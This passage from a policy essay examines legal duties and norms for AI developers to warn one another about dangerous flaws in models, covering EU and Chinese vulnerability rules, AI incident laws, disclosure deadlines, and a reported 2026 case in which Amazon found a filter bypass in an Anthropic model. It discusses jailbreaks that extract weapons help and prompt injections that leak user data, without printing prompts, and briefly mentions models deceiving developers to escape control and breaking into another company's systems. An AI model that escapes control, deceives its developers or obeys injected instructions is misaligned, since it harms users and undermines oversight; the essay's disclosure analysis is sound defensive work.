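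So for fifteen months, a manufacturer may have to tell the authorities about attacks through a faulty component, while the Act doesn't yet require it to tell the one company that can repair the component properly. Article 14 doesn't require the manufacturer to report a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, such as one its testers have just found.

### Whether the Act covers a flawed model

Suppose a company sells a phone app that runs another developer's open-weight model on the phone itself. The company discovers that hidden text in an email can make the model send the user's contacts to a stranger. From December 2027 it would probably have to tell the model's developer, because the model is part of its product and the flaw exposes data. The Act clearly covers some AI products, since Article 12 has special rules for high-risk AI systems.

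The Act is harder to apply to a model that stays on the rival's computers. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the guidance, software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses, such as a chatbot in a web browser, generally falls outside the Act. The Act does cover remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but only if the product's manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. A company whose app sends questions to the rival's model over the internet could therefore argue that it hasn't integrated a component.

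A further problem is that the weapons jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability under the Act, which defines one as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines that term to include actions that could harm computer systems, their users or "other persons". A lawyer could argue that a poisoner's victims are other persons. But the Cyber Resilience Act is about keeping products and data secure, and a model that explains nerve agents may still be secure in that sense. The American law on sharing cyber threat information has the same gap.

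The hypothetical laboratory has no duty under Article 13(6), regardless of how a court settles these questions. It tested its rival's model but built nothing with it, so the model isn't a component of any product the laboratory sells.

### China's vulnerability rules

China has had a similar duty since 1 September 2021. Article 7 of its rules on security vulnerabilities in network products, including software, requires a provider to immediately notify an upstream supplier whose product or component is vulnerable. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that providers must also report vulnerabilities in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, can be fined 50,000 to 500,000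 yuan.

Other people who find a vulnerability have no such duty, though the rules encourage them to tell the provider and report it on one of several official platforms. A Chinese laboratory that found a flaw while testing a competitor's model could therefore stay silent, but it might have to report the flaw if it had built the model into its own software. As in Europe, it is doubtful that a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons counts as a security vulnerability.

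The rules also ban giving undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider, according to Duan and Xie. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, a Chinese research team could warn an American developer directly about a flaw in its model, but couldn't share the details with a foreign coordinator. The team could share them with other foreign developers whose models had the same flaw only if each was the provider of an affected product.

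A company that warns the people who maintain a piece of software about a flaw may still be punished if a government expects to be told too. In late November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found the Log4Shell flaw and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software. A month later the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months. According to the Atlantic Council, this was apparently because Alibaba had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

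### What AI laws cover instead

AI statutes mainly cover incidents and the developer's own systems. The table lists the main reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Who must report, and what | To whom | Another company's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
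| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | National authorities | Only as part of the provider's own system |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Organisations that use high-risk systems: serious incidents and some risks | The provider and national authorities | Yes |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
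| RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models: critical safety incidents | New York State | No |

Under the exception in Article 26(5), a hospital must stop using a high-risk system and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed puts people's health at risk. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. The duty applies even if no one has been hurt yet and the hospital did not build the system. A developer could have the same duty if it used a rival's high-risk system, for example to screen job applicants, but the article would not require it to report a danger it found while testing the rival's chatbot.

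The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reports under Article 55. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. Signatories must also check outside sources, such as research papers, for signs of incidents involving their own models, and tell third parties how to report incidents. These commitments don't oblige someone who finds a flaw in another developer's model to report it, though they could help a report reach the right person.

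SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident involving one of their own models. To qualify, most incidents must have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a real break-in at another company can fall outside the law, so does a jailbreak that a competitor found in a test. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but also covers only the developer's own models.

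Legislators had practical reasons to limit these laws to each developer's own incidents. Developers have the best records of their own models, and regulators can recognise an injury more easily than a weakness. But the laws require a report only after the harm has happened, which is too late for the people an earlier warning could have protected.

### Arguments for a legal duty to warn

Information about a dangerous product is often scattered among several organisations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. In aviation, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in a federal database of aircraft collisions with wildlife and added details to another 7%. If an AI law provides for reports only from a model's developer, regulators will similarly miss what the developer's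 competitors, hosts and customers know.

A legal duty could also stop laboratories from each waiting for another to send a warning. No laboratory could excuse its silence by pointing to the others, and none would lose ground to less scrupulous competitors by spending money on warnings. The duty would also help the tester persuade a reluctant manager, since she could say that the law required a warning.

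Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If warning each other became the custom among AI developers, a court might therefore be less patient with one that didn't. But custom usually helps to show how much care a company with an existing duty should have taken. It wouldn't by itself give a developer a duty to the people a rival's system might harm, so a legislature would probably have to create one.

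### Arguments against it

The most common worry is that compulsory reporting would discourage voluntary sharing. Wei and Heim explain that a voluntary system meant for learning fails if people who report expect fines, and that few systems in practice try both to teach lessons and to punish. A laboratory that now sends its rival a frank email might instead send a lawyer's letter containing only what the law requires. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about reporting duties.

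A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could lead AI companies to stop monitoring their users, because they can't be liable for ignoring what they never learned, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits similarly discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks in their own models. A developer can even more easily avoid learning about flaws in a rival's model, because it has little need to test that model.

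Suppose developers find ten serious flaws a year in each other's models and voluntarily report six. A statute raises the share they report to 95%, but they test less and find only six flaws. They now report an average of 5.7 a year, slightly fewer than before. With these invented numbers, the statute increases reporting only if discoveries fall by less than about 37%. Nobody knows how far they would really fall, which would depend on the penalties and the work each report required.

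A duty to warn is also hard to enforce. Unlike a hospital patient's death, a jailbreak that a tester finds and tells nobody about is invisible to the authorities. They would have to rely on whistleblowers or company records, and a company that feared an inspection might tell its testers to write less down.

China's rules have prompted a separate objection, that governments may misuse the reports. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes Atlantic Council research which found that state-sponsored hackers get information that companies must give the ministry. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) adds that the rules' ambiguities could deter Chinese researchers from looking for vulnerabilities. These are serious objections to making companies give a state the details of unfixed flaws, but they are much weaker against a duty like Article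 13(6), which sends the details to the company that can fix the flaw.

A narrow statute could avoid much of the damage. It would require a developer to privately warn the affected developer about a confirmed flaw that could kill many people, and leave the sharing of lesser flaws voluntary. It would protect developers that report promptly from penalties for tests done in good faith, and punish only deliberate concealment, so a company unsure whether a result was serious would have no reason to stop testing. The law would be hard to enforce against a company determined to hide what it knew, but most companies try to obey clear laws. A developer that already wants to warn a rival would also no longer have to persuade its lawyers that this is allowed.

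## Whom to tell, what to say and how long to wait

The law mostly lets the laboratory decide how to warn its rival about the weapons jailbreak. A warning sent to the wrong inbox protects nobody, and one that reaches a newspaper with the prompts attached would show attackers how to use the jailbreak. People who report software flaws follow a customary order to avoid both mistakes. The finder saves the evidence, privately tells whoever can repair the flaw, agrees on a publication date, checks the repair, warns other developers whose products share the flaw, and only then tells the public.

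### Saving the evidence

The tester should save the exact prompts, the full answers, the date, the account, the model's name and version, and any notice that a filter was triggered. She should also record failed attempts, because ninety successes in a hundred attempts mean more than ninety in ten thousand. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of an online model usually can't see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed. If the rival changes its model, the tester's records may be the only proof that the flaw existed.

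The records are dangerous because they include ninety detailed answers about weapons. The laboratory should encrypt them, limit them to the few people who need them, and have the tester stop generating more once the pattern is clear. Sexual images of children need different treatment because possessing them can be a crime, even as evidence. FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues' reporting system, asks about such material at the start and directs anyone reporting it to the authorities instead of accepting the report.

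The laboratory would fail in its duty if it deleted the records so that it had nothing to report, or if it spent a month perfecting them while the jailbreak kept working.

### Finding someone who can act

Reports about AI models often fail to reach the right people. To find out why, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had ways to report flaws. Developers often had two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, which confused even experienced people.

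A jailbreak report is especially easy to send to the wrong team, because a jailbreak looks like a security problem but is often handled by another team. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, asks people to send jailbreaks and other safety concerns to a different address from security vulnerabilities. The reporting laboratory should use the address for model safety and also write to a named engineer if it knows one. If both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, they can use the Forum's channel.

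Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Anonymity would do little for the laboratory, because its rival can look up the account that sent the prompts. It matters more to a tester who would risk her job by reporting a flaw that her managers have decided to keep quiet about. But the rival's engineers can't easily ask an anonymous reporter questions.

A warning counts as delivered only when someone who can change the model, or order the change, has acknowledged it, so one unanswered email isn't enough.

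### What to put in the notice

AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and, because local laws differ, where the reporter was. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how quickly they must act. Only the forms from Google and the coordinator CERT/CC include this question.

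In its first message, the laboratory could state that a jailbreak, used from an ordinary paid account, got a particular version of the rival's model to answer 90 of 100 questions about weapons that could kill many people. It could add that the tester got the same result on another day and from another account, that a chemist thinks some of the answers would help an attacker, and that five people know about the jailbreak. The laboratory should also give the date when it hopes to publish a summary, and offer to send the prompts over an encrypted channel as soon as the rival names someone to receive them. The rival's engineers would then know how urgent the problem was, while an attacker who intercepted the message would learn little.

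The second message should contain the prompts and perhaps two or three of the answers. The engineers can generate the rest themselves, so there is no reason to email another company ninety sets of weapons instructions.

A notice can also be so cautious that it is useless. If the laboratory wrote only that it had "some concerns about chemistry", it could later claim to have given a warning, but the rival would not know what to look for. People inside the laboratory can also misuse a notice, for instance by forwarding it to the sales team before the rival has replied.

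### How long to wait before publishing

A private warning should come with a date for making the flaw public. Without one, the developer responsible can put off the repair for months, while the people at risk don't know they need to protect themselves. But if the date is too early, attackers can exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

Organisations that find flaws wait different lengths of time before making them public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days from the first report, whether or not a repair exists. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, has given companies 90 days, plus a month for users to install the repair. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the extra month was ending and that the 90 days would shrink in two stages. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated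 vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the period for flaws it finds in other people's software. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates from August 2026 and is the only one of the four policies written for AI systems.

| Organisation | Waiting period | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Attackers using the flaw, an unusually serious or trivial threat, or a flaw in an established standard |
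| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Attackers using the flaw, details that others have published, or a request to publish from the affected company |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if critical or high-severity and 45 otherwise | A 14-day extension if a repair is under way; 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
| Transluce | Generally no more than 60 days | Agreement with a developer that is making a good-faith effort at a repair |

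Project Zero's publication dates used to depend on when a company repaired the flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, it would publish the details of a flaw repaired on day 47 on day 77, and those of a flaw repaired on day 83 on day 113. It would now publish both on day 90. Silvanovich explains that the team finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with each company over whether a flaw counts as repaired. That argument is even stronger for AI models, because if a jailbreak worked 90 times in 100 before a repair and works 5 times in 100 afterwards, honest engineers could disagree about whether the rival has fixed it.

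Anthropic gives companies less time to repair serious flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't affect the deadline because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. She is right about the attackers' chances, but a severe flaw does more damage each day that attackers know about it. Publishing a severe flaw before the repair is ready also does more harm than publishing a mild one. The laboratory can therefore publish less detail about a severe flaw and press its rival to act on it sooner.

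These periods don't fit AI perfectly. Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a model may mean retraining it or changing its architecture, which can take longer than fixing a line of code. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter without waiting for users to install anything. Sixty days is a reasonable default for publication, but far too long to leave the weapons jailbreak open. The laboratory could ask for an acknowledgement within two days, a temporary filter within a week and a lasting repair before publication. No standard sets these shorter deadlines, and the rival may have good reasons to propose others.

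Unlike Project Zero, a competitor also has a stake in the disclosure date. If the laboratory plans to launch a model in nine weeks, publishing its rival's flaw that same week would be convenient. It would wrong the people at risk if, because of the launch, it refused the rival ten more days to finish a repair, and equally if it set no date and let the rival postpone the repair indefinitely.

### How Transluce divides flaws

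Transluce reports flaws privately first only when they are what it calls security vulnerabilities. These must be reproducible and meet three conditions. People must widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, it must be able to cause concrete harm soon by giving malicious actors meaningful help, and a specific technical repair must be feasible. Ordinary holes in computer security usually qualify, as do the few most serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, including universal jailbreaks and those involving biological or offensive cyber capabilities.

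Transluce classes most other problems as behavioural flaws, including sycophancy, deception, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing such a flaw. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The two kinds of information are treated differently because they help different people. A parent who learns that a chatbot encourages teenagers to starve themselves can stop her son using it, and the news doesn't help any attacker. Keeping it private for 60 days would only expose more teenagers. But someone who learns the wording of a weapons jailbreak can only use it to attack.

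A competitor still has reasons to tell the developer about a behavioural flaw before or at the same time as the public. The developer can correct errors in the findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic were able to do in their 2025 exercise, and a rival's accusation is easier to believe if the accused company has had a chance to answer it. Delaying publication by an hour is usually harmless, but delaying it by two months usually isn't.

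Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but there may be no known way to repair a particular one. Read strictly, the condition that a repair be feasible would make such a jailbreak a behavioural flaw, and the developer might get no advance notice. That would be a mistake, because the developer could still restrict or withdraw the model, and developers need the most time when the repair is hardest.

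Transluce also reserves the right not to give advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. A small non-profit has to protect itself, and developers that want early warnings should stop threatening the people who send them. But the finder owes the warning to the people at risk, so a finder that fears retaliation should try another route, such as a coordinator, before deciding not to warn the developer.

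Confidentiality agreements are another exception. Evaluators sometimes sign them to get special access to a model, and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy within the limits of these agreements. Because this conflict is easier to avoid than to resolve, an evaluator can ask before signing for a clause that lets it report any flaw that could kill people. It should hesitate to sign if the developer refuses.

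Transluce designed its disclosure policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations of AI. Point 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. The standard isn't aimed at a laboratory that tests a competitor for its own purposes, because that laboratory isn't an independent evaluator, but the laboratory could still publish a policy. Its rivals would then know what to expect, and the laboratory would find it harder to invent a convenient rule after discovering a flaw.

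### Whether rediscovery by AI calls for shorter periods

Waiting is safest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. Silvanovich thinks others are now much more likely to find a software flaw, because language models help many people find the same ones. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its change, saying that a bug one model can find "is increasingly likely to be found by another" (quoted in ITPro, *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*).

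There is some evidence for this. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher and several distributors of the Linux operating system agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but within hours other people had independently found and published the same kind of flaw.

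In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, asked whether there was any point in keeping a flaw secret if a language model had found it. He also worried that companies might train their models on the reports people paste into them, which would help the next user find the flaw (quoted by Walton, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people should treat such flaws as already public (quoted by Tarreau, 2026, in the same discussion).

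Google's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of duplicates would rise with the number of reports even if the share of duplicates stayed constant. All of these examples also concern software. An attacker may be unlikely to find the exact wording of the laboratory's jailbreak, but if the model has dozens of other universal jailbreaks, he only needs to find one. In that case, keeping a single jailbreak secret protects people less than it seems to.

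Even if rediscovery is common, a shorter deadline helps only if it leads to a faster repair. Suppose the rival, left to itself, would repair the jailbreak on day 60. Attackers have a constant chance of finding it each week, and publishing it in full would tell all of them at once. If h is the daily rate at which they find it, the expected number of days on which they can use it before a repair on day T is

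T − (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ h

The table compares a repair on day 60 without publication with the two possible results of a 30-day deadline. The rival may meet the deadline, or it may miss it and take until day 60 anyway, in which case attackers have the jailbreak for the whole second month.

| Weekly chance that attackers find the jailbreak | No deadline | Deadline met | Deadline missed |
|---|---|---|---|
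| 1% | 2.5 days | 0.6 days | 30.6 days |
| 10% | 20.5 days | 5.9 days | 35.9 days |

If the weekly chance of rediscovery is 1%, the deadline makes people safer on average only if the rival meets it at least 94% of the time. If the chance is 10%, the rival needs to meet it only 51% of the time. The risk of rediscovery is therefore a good reason to set shorter deadlines, provided that developers can work faster.

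Many software maintainers apparently can't keep up with the flaws reported to them. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629, or about 12%. The proportion may rise, since many of the reports seem to have been recent. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes one maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, who received 45 reports from Anthropic, analysed 34 and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. ITPro reports that the cyber researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

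Companies that receive many of Project Zero's reports also feared a sudden change. They told Silvanovich that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the flaws her team found before worse ones reported by other people, or to stop trying to meet deadlines at all. Project Zero is moving to a 30-day deadline in stages partly for this reason.

The laboratory's rival has paid engineers and runs the model itself, so it is better placed to fix a flaw quickly than a volunteer who maintains free software. Thirty days for a serious jailbreak therefore isn't unreasonable. If the rival misses the deadline and the laboratory publishes only a summary, attackers don't get the jailbreak from it, which removes most of the danger in the table's last column.

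### Checking the repair

When the rival announces a repair, the laboratory should run its test again, because developers sometimes block the examples in a report without correcting the underlying weakness. Transluce sometimes guards against this by withholding part of what it knows, such as some of the prompts that worked.

For example, the laboratory could send its rival 60 of the 100 questions and keep 40. If the rival's model later refuses the 60 but still answers 35 of the 40, the rival has blocked the questions it was sent without fixing the jailbreak. If the model refuses all 40, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a jailbreak that still works up to about 7% of the time could plausibly fail 40 times in a row. The laboratory should keep back only as many questions as it needs for this test, and should share even those if they would help the rival's engineers understand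 the flaw.

Checking whether the jailbreak still works takes an afternoon, so the laboratory has little excuse for skipping it if it still has access to the model. It doesn't have to supervise the rival's engineers or test every later version. But if the jailbreak still works, the laboratory must tell the rival, which may otherwise think the problem is solved and stop looking.

### Warning other developers with the same flaw

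A rival that is warned about a flaw probably won't tell anyone else. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports about AI flaws don't pass them on by default. Although 8 of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' models and a laboratory warns only one of those companies, the other four companies' models may stay dangerous.

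The laboratory should therefore try a few of its questions on other leading models, including any of its own. It should warn every developer whose model answers them, and send the warnings at roughly the same time, because one company's visible fix can prompt attackers to try the other models. Similarly, when a software flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information needed to respond before the finding becomes public.

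In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere told OpenAI about a flaw that could leak data, then waited before publishing their work. Anthropic confidentially briefed academic researchers as well as competitors before it published a jailbreak on 2 April 2024.

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If every company has an independent 2% chance of leaking the prompts, the chance of a leak is 18% with 10 companies and 64% with 50. The laboratory can reduce this risk by sending the prompts only to developers whose models it knows to be vulnerable. It can give others a general description and offer to test their models.

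FLARE-AI would make reporting easier. The finder fills in one form and chooses recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system sends each recipient a machine-readable report. By default it doesn't store reports or ask who wrote them, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form would also make it easy to choose too many recipients. A finder with a weapons jailbreak should choose only those who can reduce the danger, which rules out public databases.

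### When to involve a coordinator or a government

A coordinator is most useful when the affected developer doesn't answer, when many developers share the flaw, or when the finder is afraid to write under its own name. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC staff first check the report and decide whether to take it on. If they accept, they contact the affected company themselves and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to reach it. The date is somewhat negotiable, and CERT/CC may publish earlier if it has significant evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

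How long a developer should wait for an answer depends on the danger. From January, Anthropic will turn to a coordinator after 15 days without a reply to its report of a software flaw, instead of the current 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. For a jailbreak that lets anyone get help with a nerve agent, three or four days would be long enough to wait.

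The coordinator CERT/CC can turn down valid reports because they are not severe enough or because it lacks the staff. Its experience is mainly with software, and it may not have anyone who can judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work. If it declines, the laboratory still has to find another way to reach the rival, because the declined report will not have protected anyone.

A government can look for an attacker, prepare hospitals or put pressure on a company that refuses to act, which neither a coordinator nor a developer can do. Officials became involved in June 2026, for instance, after Amazon's finding in Claude Fable 5. The laboratory should go to a government if it sees signs that someone is planning an attack, if the developer knows about a deadly flaw and won't deal with it, or if the developer can't remove the danger. If an attack seems close, the laboratory should contact the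 government and the developer on the same day.

Most officials need to know which model is affected, what it helps people do, how sure the laboratory is, and what the developer has said, but they don't need the prompts. A government institute that can test models may need more, though the laboratory should first ask who will read the material and whether anyone could use it for an attack. The laboratory usually has no reason to tell a government about an ordinary flaw that the developer is already repairing.

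### Dangerous details and models nobody can recall

Publishing a flaw lets customers decide whether to trust the model and helps researchers look for similar flaws. But true information can also help attackers, a risk known as an information hazard. A finder can reduce this risk by giving each audience only the information it can use.

The people at risk from the weapons jailbreak have no use for its exact wording, but they can use a summary stating that the model answered dangerous questions, when the laboratory told its rival and how long the repair took. If the flaw instead lets a hidden instruction on a web page make an AI agent leak its user's emails, users need to know soon which feature to switch off.

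A laboratory can announce a flaw early without describing it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the deadline. Outsiders can then see whether the company is taking too long. Announcing early is riskier for a jailbreak, because merely hearing that a popular model has one may prompt hundreds of people to look for it, which requires only access to the chatbot and some spare time. For flaws that could cause mass casualties, the laboratory should wait until the rival has at least contained the danger before naming the model.

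More detail is usually safe to share after the repair. Google says it will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 onward if it paid at least $10,000 for them, but not until 30 days after the repair. Some details should stay private even then, because a recipe for a nerve agent, for example, is just as dangerous after the model stops giving it. Transluce may withhold anything that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific instructions for producing chemical or biological weapons, and may tell the affected developer more than it tells the public.

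It may never be safe to publish the method for an open-weight model, because the flawed copies stay in circulation. The developer and the companies that host the model can use the 60 days to prepare a corrected version and filters. The notice to the developer should explain which released versions are affected and whether the danger comes from a weak refusal or from the information the model contains. Hosts need examples that their filters should catch. To prepare, a public health agency may need to know that the model gives useful help with a particular kind of weapon, but it doesn't need the question that produced the answer.

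The developer may not know which companies built products on the model, so a public announcement is the only practical way to warn them. It should identify the affected versions and recommend a replacement or a filter, but leave out the prompts.

If the laboratory publicly calls its rival's model dangerous but won't show anyone the evidence, the public can't tell whether it has found a serious flaw or is promoting itself. The laboratory could ask a coordinator or an outside specialist to check the evidence and confirm the result. If nobody is willing to do so, it should at least let the rival publish a reply alongside the laboratory's statement.

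## Amazon's finding in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit holes in software better than all but the most skilled human experts, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to stop people using those abilities for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the filters. Amazon's chief executive told the US government, and by Friday night nobody could use either model.

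Amazon was the finder and Anthropic was the affected developer. Unlike the invented laboratory, Amazon had invested billions of dollars in the developer whose model it tested. It also went to officials within two days of the model's release.

### From release to return

Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But some officials were uneasy. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos.

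On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, after a day of calls, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even within the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone at about 10 p.m. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a leading AI model.

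Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

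A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a filter can be strong in general and still miss one technique.

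### Who told whom

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but don't say how they know. If so, Anthropic had at most two days' notice before Jassy spoke to Bessent. Anthropic doesn't say in its timeline when it received the researchers' report or who sent it, but it had reviewed a report by the evening of 12 June. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the disclosure of software flaws, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion of the paper, and that nobody expected the export order. Her wording suggests that Anthropic had the paper before the order, but she gives no date. Amazon probably warned Anthropic first, but neither company has publicly confirmed it. It isn't known whether Amazon used the Frontier Model Forum's channel.

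The contact with officials is better documented, although accounts differ about who started it. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the flaw during a scheduled White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' leading models. However, Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Anthropic's new model. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests because of such a request.

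At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. The public doesn't know who the others were, whether they had found anything themselves, or whether they told Anthropic.

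Accounts of Friday conflict more sharply. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and wouldn't say what the threat was. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the 90-minute deadline after the letter, but the earlier time is more credible because it comes from someone at the company.

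### What each side says

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, said the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Anthropic objected to treating a narrow flaw as grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

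Testers who find no universal jailbreak may still find more limited ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for Fable within hours, according to Anthropic's documentation. On 30 June Anthropic also acknowledged that in one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned this.

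David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined. Sacks rejected the idea that a way to operate a cyberweapon could be a minor matter.

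A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that the issue wasn't real and the company would do nothing. Anthropic may have argued that the flaw was minor and refused to withdraw the model, without refusing to repair it. The public can't tell which account is right without a record of the calls.

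Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson, describing the company as a leading cloud provider, told several outlets that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon doesn't share the details. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) reports that Amazon would not confirm it had tested Anthropic's models.

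Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nobody has made the evidence public, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House didn't raise the suspicion when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

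### Severity and certainty

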